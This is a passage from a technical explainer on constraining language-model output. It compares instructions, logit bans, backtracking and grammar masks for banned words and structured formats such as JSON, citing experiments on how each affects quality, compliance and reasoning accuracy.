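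| Method | Quality | Spirit of the rule | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Instruction and ban | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Instruction and backtracking | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

The instruction to avoid a letter failed every time on its own. Adding the logit ban removed the letter, but the model often misspelled the word it had been about to write instead of choosing another. With the letter I banned, it wrote "unches" for "inches". In other texts, it replaced a forbidden letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same.

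Backtracking worked better because it can undo earlier choices. An ordinary ban blocks the next token but keeps everything before it, so a model that has written "anch" and can't continue with "ored" ends up with "anchered". Melcer and colleagues' method can return to an earlier point, usually one where the model had several plausible options, and continue differently. It backtracks at random, in a way that keeps the result closer to what the model would have written if it never produced texts with the banned letter.

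### Banning whole phrases

Paech and colleagues used backtracking to remove clichés, such as "voice barely above a whisper", from fiction. Their software lets the model write until it completes a listed phrase. It then returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where the strength s runs from 0 to 1, and samples again. This is equivalent to adding a bias of about −23s to the token's logit, and the software applies it only where the phrase occurred.

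An experiment with Gemma 3 12B compared backtracking with token biases of −100, using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 forbidden patterns. With the longest list, token bans reduced writing quality from about 68 out of 100 to 28 and made the texts repetitive and incoherent. Backtracking removed all the listed phrases and left quality slightly above its original level. These lists are much longer than most developers need, and banning a handful of tokens would do far less damage.

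Backtracking, however, reduced tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, although an implementation built into the serving software might be faster. Paech and colleagues also trained models to avoid the phrases, which removed 83% to 92% of them from Gemma's output without slowing generation.

Another test compared prompts for ordinary stories with prompts for stories that used a particular forbidden phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, equivalent to a bias of about −9, backtracking removed 90% of the forbidden phrases from the ordinary stories but let the model use them when the prompt asked for them.

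At a strength of 0.2, a forbidden word can still appear after backtracking. In an essay on tapestry weaving, "Tapestry" might have a probability of 99% and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.05%. Backtracking lowers "Tapestry" to 0.99%, which is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural". The software also excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so "Tapestry" is the only option left. In an ordinary story, where several other words would fit, the same reduction would usually remove it.

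A prompt that clearly calls for a word can therefore override a soft ban on it, but not a hard ban. Paech and colleagues write that instructing a model to avoid a list of words has limited success and may backfire, but they did not include such an instruction among the methods they compared.

### Bans and instructions in a game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words printed on a card, and other players try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models write descriptions of at most 30 words for 194 Italian cards. They compared five conditions, four of which they tested on both models:

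1. The prompt asked for a description and gave no restriction.
2. The prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
3. The software banned all tokens that matched the forbidden words or their stems before the model started writing.
4. The software checked each completed word and backtracked if it matched.

The fifth condition, tested only on Gemma, used activation steering to push the model away from the forbidden concepts without listing the words in the prompt. Only 55.7% of the resulting descriptions followed the rules.

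For the other four conditions, the table shows how many descriptions followed all the rules of the game and, in brackets, the share that gave away the target word.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% (1.5%) | 24.7% (12.9%) | 34.0% (4.1%) |
| Instruction | 91.2% (1.5%) | 72.2% (3.1%) | 97.4% (2.1%) |
| Bans set in advance | 98.5% (1.5%) | 82.5% (17.5%) | 92.3% (7.7%) |
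| Bans with backtracking | 96.4% (3.6%) | 82.0% (17.5%) | 87.1% (12.4%) |

Bans did better than the instruction for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. With reasoning, they did worse because the descriptions contained the target word, which neither the bans nor the prompt ruled out. The bans set in advance still blocked every forbidden word, and backtracking missed only 1% to 2%.

Bans probably make this mistake more likely. If the most natural words for a description are banned, their probability goes to the remaining words, including the target. The instruction made the mistake less likely for gpt-oss-20b, even though it didn't mention the target. A list of words to avoid may have been enough for the model to recognise the game and its other rule.

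The experiment by Candussio and colleagues most likely compares instructions alone with bans alone, rather than testing the two together. They print one prompt with the list of forbidden words and one without it, but do not say which they used with the bans. The target-word rates suggest they used the one without the list. When gpt-oss-20b saw the list and didn't reason, it gave away the target 3.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% with no restriction and 17.5% under the bans.

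The bans set in advance also blocked many harmless words. One card forbids the exclamation "per la miseria", which contains the common words "per" (for) and "la" (the). The software treated each of these as a forbidden stem and banned 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza" (width), which starts with "la". On average, it banned 469 tokens per card.

#### Whether the descriptions still worked

People guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written under bans and 23% of those written under the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that bans force the model to find precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes it too cautious. This would fit Holtzman and West's finding that models told to avoid a word's associations write about something else entirely.

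The evidence for this advantage is weak. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the descriptions written under bans may also have contained the target word, which would make guessing trivial.

A test with Gemma as the guesser largely avoids the second problem for Gemma's own descriptions, because very few of them gave away the target. The target's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely tokens for 24.7% of descriptions written with no restriction, 17.5% under bans set in advance and 11.3% under the instruction. Both methods seem to make descriptions less informative, and the instruction more so.

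Human players did far better than either. Other people guessed 85% of the targets from descriptions people wrote with time to think, and 95% from spontaneous ones. People can clearly write short, useful descriptions without the forbidden words, so the models' difficulty isn't simply that the rules make the task impossible.

### When to tell the model about a ban

If a ban works perfectly, adding an instruction can't reduce the number of forbidden words any further. In the two-by-two test for additivity, that number is zero whenever the ban is on, so the interaction is equal in size and opposite in sign to the instruction's effect without the ban. The interaction doesn't measure whether the combination is useful, because the reason to add an instruction is to improve the rest of the text.

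None of these studies compares all four combinations of instruction and ban. Melcer and colleagues tested an instruction with and without a ban, but not a ban alone. Candussio and colleagues seem to have tested each alone. The argument for combining them therefore has to draw on results from different models and tasks.

An instruction should help most when the model would otherwise be likely to use the word. A ban takes effect only when the word is about to appear, and by then the sentence may need it. A model that has written "The capital of France is" can't finish well without "Paris". If the prompt states the rule, the model can build the sentence differently from the start.

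Adding an instruction also means that the ban changes the other tokens' probabilities less. In Rana's successes, the probability of the forbidden word's first token fell from 93% to 22%. Banning a token with a probability of 93% multiplies the probabilities of all the others by 14, so the model has to choose from tokens that had a combined probability of only 7%. At 22%, the factor is only 1.3. Even in the failures, where the probability fell from 94% to 86%, the instruction would reduce the factor from 17 to 7.

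How much an instruction helps depends on whether the model can plan around the rule. On the Taboo cards, reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with the instruction from 72.2% to 97.4%, probably because the model could check a draft against the list before answering. Mistral 7B was also told which letter to avoid, but it couldn't plan a text without that letter, so the logit ban produced misspellings. For such a model, backtracking is likely to help more than a clearer instruction.

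An instruction not to use a word is more likely to do harm when the word was already improbable. A story about a fishing trip would rarely mention a violin, so a logit ban on "violin" would almost never change the story, but an instruction that names the word could bring music into it or make the model avoid the subject conspicuously. If naming the word raises its probability, as it sometimes did in Rana's experiment, a logit ban will shift that extra probability to other tokens, some of which may begin a misspelling or a close synonym.

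A developer can estimate which case applies by generating some texts without restrictions and counting how often the word appears. If the word is common, the prompt should probably mention the rule. If it is rare, a silent ban is safer, or backtracking if the word consists of several tokens. A silent ban also makes more sense for long lists, such as Paech and colleagues' 8,000 patterns, because a prompt naming them all would be very long and full of the phrases the developer wants to avoid.

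Banning words isn't enough to make a model avoid a whole idea. For example, banning "wait" and similar words didn't stop reasoning models from checking their work. Telling the model what to write about instead may help. Holtzman and West gave models a second word to focus on. With Llama 4, a guesser's accuracy at identifying the secret word fell from 79% to 51%, about chance, while the replacement word became detectable 71% of the time. The method also helped with Opus and DeepSeek V3.2, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

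## Enforcing an output format together with a prompt that asks for it

Software that reads a model's output often needs it in an exact format, and one missing bracket can make the output unreadable. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, enforce it by banning tokens that would break it, or do both. Enforcing a format usually means banning most of the vocabulary, and the banned tokens change as the text grows, whereas a word ban removes the same few tokens at every step.

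The developer first writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are legal, or a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the values they can take. At each step, the software then does the following:

1. It passes the text so far to a parser, a program that tracks where the text stands in the grammar.
2. It finds every token that could still lead to a legal text.
3. It bans all the others. This set of bans is the mask.
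4. It rescales the remaining probabilities, as after any ban.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an early version of grammar-constrained decoding, which works with any sampling method but needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The hardest part to program is matching the model's tokens to the grammar's symbols. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, one token may contain several symbols or only a fragment of one.

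### A short JSON example

JSON is a common format for exchanging data, in which braces enclose named fields and their values. Suppose a user asks how many weeks there are in 294 days, and the schema requires a single field called "answer" that contains a whole number. The correct output is {"answer": 42}. The table shows how much probability the model might give to all the legal tokens together at each step, under a prompt that only asks the question and one that also asks for this format. (The figures are invented, and the example ignores optional spaces.)

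| Text so far | Legal next tokens | Question only | Question and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Opening brace | 0.01% | 98% |
| { | The field name in quotation marks | 5% | 99% |
| {"answer": | Digits or a minus sign | 60% | 99.9% |
| {"answer": 42 | More digits or the closing brace | 95% | 99.9% |
| {"answer": 42} | End of text | 70% | 99% |

If the legal tokens have total probability L, the mask multiplies each one's probability by 1/L. At the first step, this factor is 1.02 under the prompt that asks for JSON and 10,000 under the other prompt. The KL divergence between the masked and original probabilities at a step is −ln L, which is 0.02 for the first prompt and 9.2 for the second. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that the distortion depends on how much probability the model gives to legal continuations.

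Once the mask has forced the text to start with a brace, the model is more likely to continue in JSON, which is part of what the prompt is meant to achieve. But without the mask, the model might have started by dividing 294 by 7, whereas this schema requires it to give the number immediately.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested masks that agreed with the prompt and masks that contradicted it. They asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews with one word, Positive or Negative. A mask that allowed only these two words left accuracy unchanged in three models and raised it by 0.2 percentage points in the fourth. When the mask instead allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Good" and "Disappointing", and the prompt stayed the same, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The models still labelled 76% to 86% of the reviews correctly, so their ranking of unlikely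 tokens remained informative.

### When a legal opening leads to the wrong answer

A mask allows any token that can lead to a legal text, however unlikely the model is to go on to write one. Suppose a form has a country field whose legal values include "America" and "United Arab Emirates" but not "United States", and the user lives in Texas. The model gives "United" a probability of 90% and "America" 10%. After "United", it continues with "States" 99% of the time and "Arab Emirates" 1%. After "America", it closes the field 90% of the time and otherwise adds something illegal, such as "(USA)".

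| Answer | No mask | Legal texts in their original proportions | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (illegal) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| America | 9.0% | 90.9% | 10% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| Other illegal answers | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Both openings are legal, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 90% and 10%. Once the model has written "United", the mask allows only "Arab Emirates". Discarding all illegal texts and keeping the rest in proportion would instead give "America" a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.009), or 90.9%, so adjusting each step again gives a different result from adjusting whole texts.

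The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish the text legally after it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes this as

p(v | s, legal) = p(v | s) · h(s, v) / h(s),

where s is the text so far, v is the next token and h is the chance of a legal ending. It is the correction that Cohen and colleagues derived for any reward, applied to a reward that rules out illegal texts. In the example, it favours "America" by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 logits. A mask in effect treats every chance above zero as certainty.

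The prompt can solve most of this problem. If it lists the allowed countries and the model then gives "America" a probability of 98%, the masked output will be the wrong country at most 2% of the time. Without the list, the error is hard to notice because the output has the right format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as more worrying than invalid JSON.

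### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the distortion with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then added a mask that allowed only 00000 or any five-digit binary string starting with 1. Eight of the allowed strings end in 1, but only 30% of the masked outputs did. The prompt didn't mention the mask's rules, so the model often started with 0, and the mask then forced every remaining digit to be 0.

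Their goal, grammar-aligned decoding, is to sample legal texts in their original proportions. Their method, ASAp, starts as an ordinary mask. After generating each text, it records how much probability the model gave to illegal tokens at each step and lowers its estimates of h accordingly. In the country example, after generating "United Arab Emirates" once, ASAp would have recorded that 99% of the probability after "United" is illegal, and the next text would start with "United" only 8% of the time.

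Real grammars have many more openings, so learning takes much longer. Park and colleagues generated 2,000 programs per task with Mistral 7B. On one task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, while the mask produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct programs and the mask produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same set of tasks. On some tasks, ASAp had barely moved closer to the target distribution after 2,000 attempts.

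Later methods try to reach the same goal faster. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start with a text generated under the mask, regenerate everything after a randomly chosen point, and accept or reject the new version according to its probability. In one of their tasks, only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs from Llama 3.1 8B were legal, so discarding illegal texts would have been very wasteful. The backtracking method of Melcer and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses less computation but allows some distortion. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model under the mask, with rewards for complete outputs.

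In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate h in advance. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 unconstrained texts and train a small model to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether the finished text will be legal. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to the token's logit. The table gives the divergence from the ideal distribution and the time per text for Mistral 7B, averaged over 14 grammars for short formulas.

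| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Mask alone | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, at most 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| Mask, corrected using parser state and token | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Mask, corrected using token only | 0.13 | 2.5 |

The last row amounts to a fixed logit bias on top of a mask. It did better than the mask alone on only 7 of the 14 grammars, while the version with the parser's state did better on 12. Whether a token leads to a legal ending depends too much on what came before for a fixed bias to work reliably. The experiment measured how closely each method preserved the model's own preferences, not whether the formulas were correct.

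### The dispute over reasoning

A mask can also affect the content of an answer, especially if the model must reason in the required format. *Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML, and reported that reasoning was significantly worse in the required formats. Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), written on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for enforcing formats. He argued that the comparison used different prompts for the two kinds of answer.

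The largest gap was on a task that asks for the last letters of four names, where Llama 3 8B Instruct scored about 70% with free-form answers and below 10% with JSON. Kurt found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing any fields. He reran the task with prompts that described the required output:

| Prompt | No mask | Mask |
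|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 66% | 68% |
| JSON | 73% | 77% |

The interaction is only 2 percentage points, but each prompt had its own mask, so this is not a clean two-by-two test. On the 150 questions, the mask's 4-point gain with the JSON prompt corresponds to six more correct answers. The masks also required a four-letter answer, so they supplied information about the solution as well as the format.

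The scoring method affected measured accuracy more than the mask did. When Kurt applied three methods of extracting answers to the same recorded plain-text outputs, accuracy was 35%, 57% or 61%, depending on the method. He makes a good case that the original comparison was unfair, but his reply covers only one model and three tasks. Another review, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), accepted his criticism for that model but did not conclude that formats are harmless.

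### Separating the instruction from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separately measured the effects of asking for a format in the prompt and of enforcing it, in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used maths, science and logic problems and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They did not mark an answer wrong for errors in its format.

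| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form prompt, no mask | – | 61.5% |
| Format instruction, no mask | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format instruction and mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The instruction lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Grammar-aligned decoding can only recover losses caused by the mask, which limits how much it could help. Lee and colleagues left out the condition with the mask but no format instruction because it produced incoherent text, so their results can't show whether the two effects are additive.

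In some cases, the mask had a larger effect than the averages suggest. For maths problems in JSON, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points with the instruction alone and 11.0 with the instruction and the mask. A developer whose software rejects invalid answers may still prefer the mask, since it raised the share of valid outputs by more than 36 points.

One likely reason the instruction lowers accuracy is that it changes how much reasoning the model writes down. The formatted output was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of comparisons, and the median change across all comparisons was a reduction of 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when the output got much shorter or much longer, with or without the mask.

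Among hosted models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average with the instruction than without it. However, some masks greatly reduced GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy. On maths problems in XML, it scored 2.7 points below the free-form level with the instruction alone and 59.4 points below with both the instruction and the mask. It often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. This did not happen with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training for structured output did not carry over to other formats. A mask can therefore reduce accuracy even when the prompt asks for the format.

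Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the mask's effect on format from its effect on content. They used the same last-letters task as Kurt, with no worked examples, and counted answers in the wrong format as incorrect. The model either reasoned inside a JSON field or reasoned in plain text and then gave its answer in JSON. The table shows accuracy with no mask, with a mask for the format only, and with a mask that also required exactly four letters.

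| Model | Reasoning | No mask | Format mask | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Inside JSON | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| | Before JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Inside JSON | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| | Before JSON | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Inside JSON | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| | Before JSON | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
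| | Before JSON | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

The format mask made a large difference only when the model often failed to produce valid JSON by itself. Many of these failures were trivial, such as putting correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, so the gains are little evidence of better reasoning. Requiring the answer to have four letters helped more consistently. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the mask led it to write "oyaa". The prompts did not state that the answer had four letters, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding that to the prompt would have worked as well.

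Llama's 2% is far below the 77% that Kurt reported for what seems to be the same model and task, also with JSON and a mask. Among other differences, his prompt included a worked example and used the model's chat format. The example alone may not explain the gap, since adding one lowered accuracy with masked JSON in five of the six Qwen models that Nguyen and colleagues tested this way. Still, the gap shows that results with a mask depend heavily on the rest of the setup.

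Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for the same prompt and reasoning, a mask never lowers the probability of a correct answer that is legal. The mask divides that probability by the total probability of the legal tokens at each step, which is never above one. The country example is consistent with this result because "America" rises from 9% to 10%. But "United Arab Emirates" rises from 0.9% to 90%, mostly by taking probability from "United States", which a person would have accepted. The proof doesn't cover a mask that changes the reasoning.

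A model's ability affects both how much a structured prompt harms it and how much a mask helps it. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that the same structured prompt can be neutral for strong models and severely harmful for weak ones. It also cites a study that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In programming, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a mask well suited to the task helps small models more than large ones. Small models probably make more syntax errors for the mask to prevent, but also have more trouble reasoning in an unfamiliar format.

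### Reasoning freely before the formatted answer

If the damage comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, the developer can separate them. The model can answer freely in one call and put the answer into the format in a second, or it can reason freely within a single call, with the mask switched on only for the final answer.

The table shows results from Lee and colleagues for Qwen3 32B on maths problems answered in JSON. Each figure is the change in percentage points from free-form answers without a mask, with the same hidden reasoning setting (on or off).

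| Method | Format instruction | Format instruction and mask |
|---|---|---|
| One call | −5.3 | −9.8 |
| One call with hidden reasoning | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Two calls | +2.2 | +1.0 |

Once the model had reasoned freely, neither the instruction nor the mask had much effect. Across all models, tasks and formats, using a second call to reformat a free-form answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Hidden reasoning improved it in 43 and lowered it in 11. The two-call method was sometimes more accurate than the free-form answers, even though the second call was meant only to reformat them. This may be partly because the reformatted answers were easier to extract or because the model corrected some answers in the second call.

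Small models can gain even more from a free draft. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* measured the share of GSM8K answers that were both correct and valid JSON. Writing a draft first raised that share from 15.2% to 39.0% in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 49.4% to 73.9% in one with 1.5 billion.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids the second call by switching on the mask when the model produces a trigger token, such as the one that ends its text. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues with both masks in place, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K to 77.8%, from 71.8% with reasoning inside JSON. For Qwen3 8B, the gain was only 0.5 points, and the model did better on the last-letters task when it reasoned inside JSON. Switching added fewer than 15 tokens to the output and avoided computing masks during the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues cite JSONSchemaBench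 (2025), a benchmark of structured outputs, as finding that this computation grows with the format's complexity.

CRANE (2025) instead switches the grammar on and off at markers in the text, so the model can alternate between free reasoning and formal expressions. According to Lee and colleagues, the CRANE paper supports this approach with a proof that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can compute. Extra tokens let the model carry out more steps.

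Separating the two tasks works less well for writing. When Qwen3 8B had to write directly in LaTeX, its quality score fell by 13.7 points. A second call reduced the loss to 6.1 points, but hidden reasoning in a single call reduced it only to 11.9. The model can work out the answer to a maths problem in hidden reasoning before it starts the output, but it still has to compose prose while producing the markup.

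Delaying the mask also weakens its guarantee. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) starts the mask at the marker that closes the model's reasoning. If the model runs out of tokens before writing that marker, the answer is empty. A model might also skip the reasoning and answer immediately, in which case software waiting for the closing marker would never apply the mask. For models that could do this, the method restricts the first token to either the marker that opens the reasoning or the start of a legal answer.
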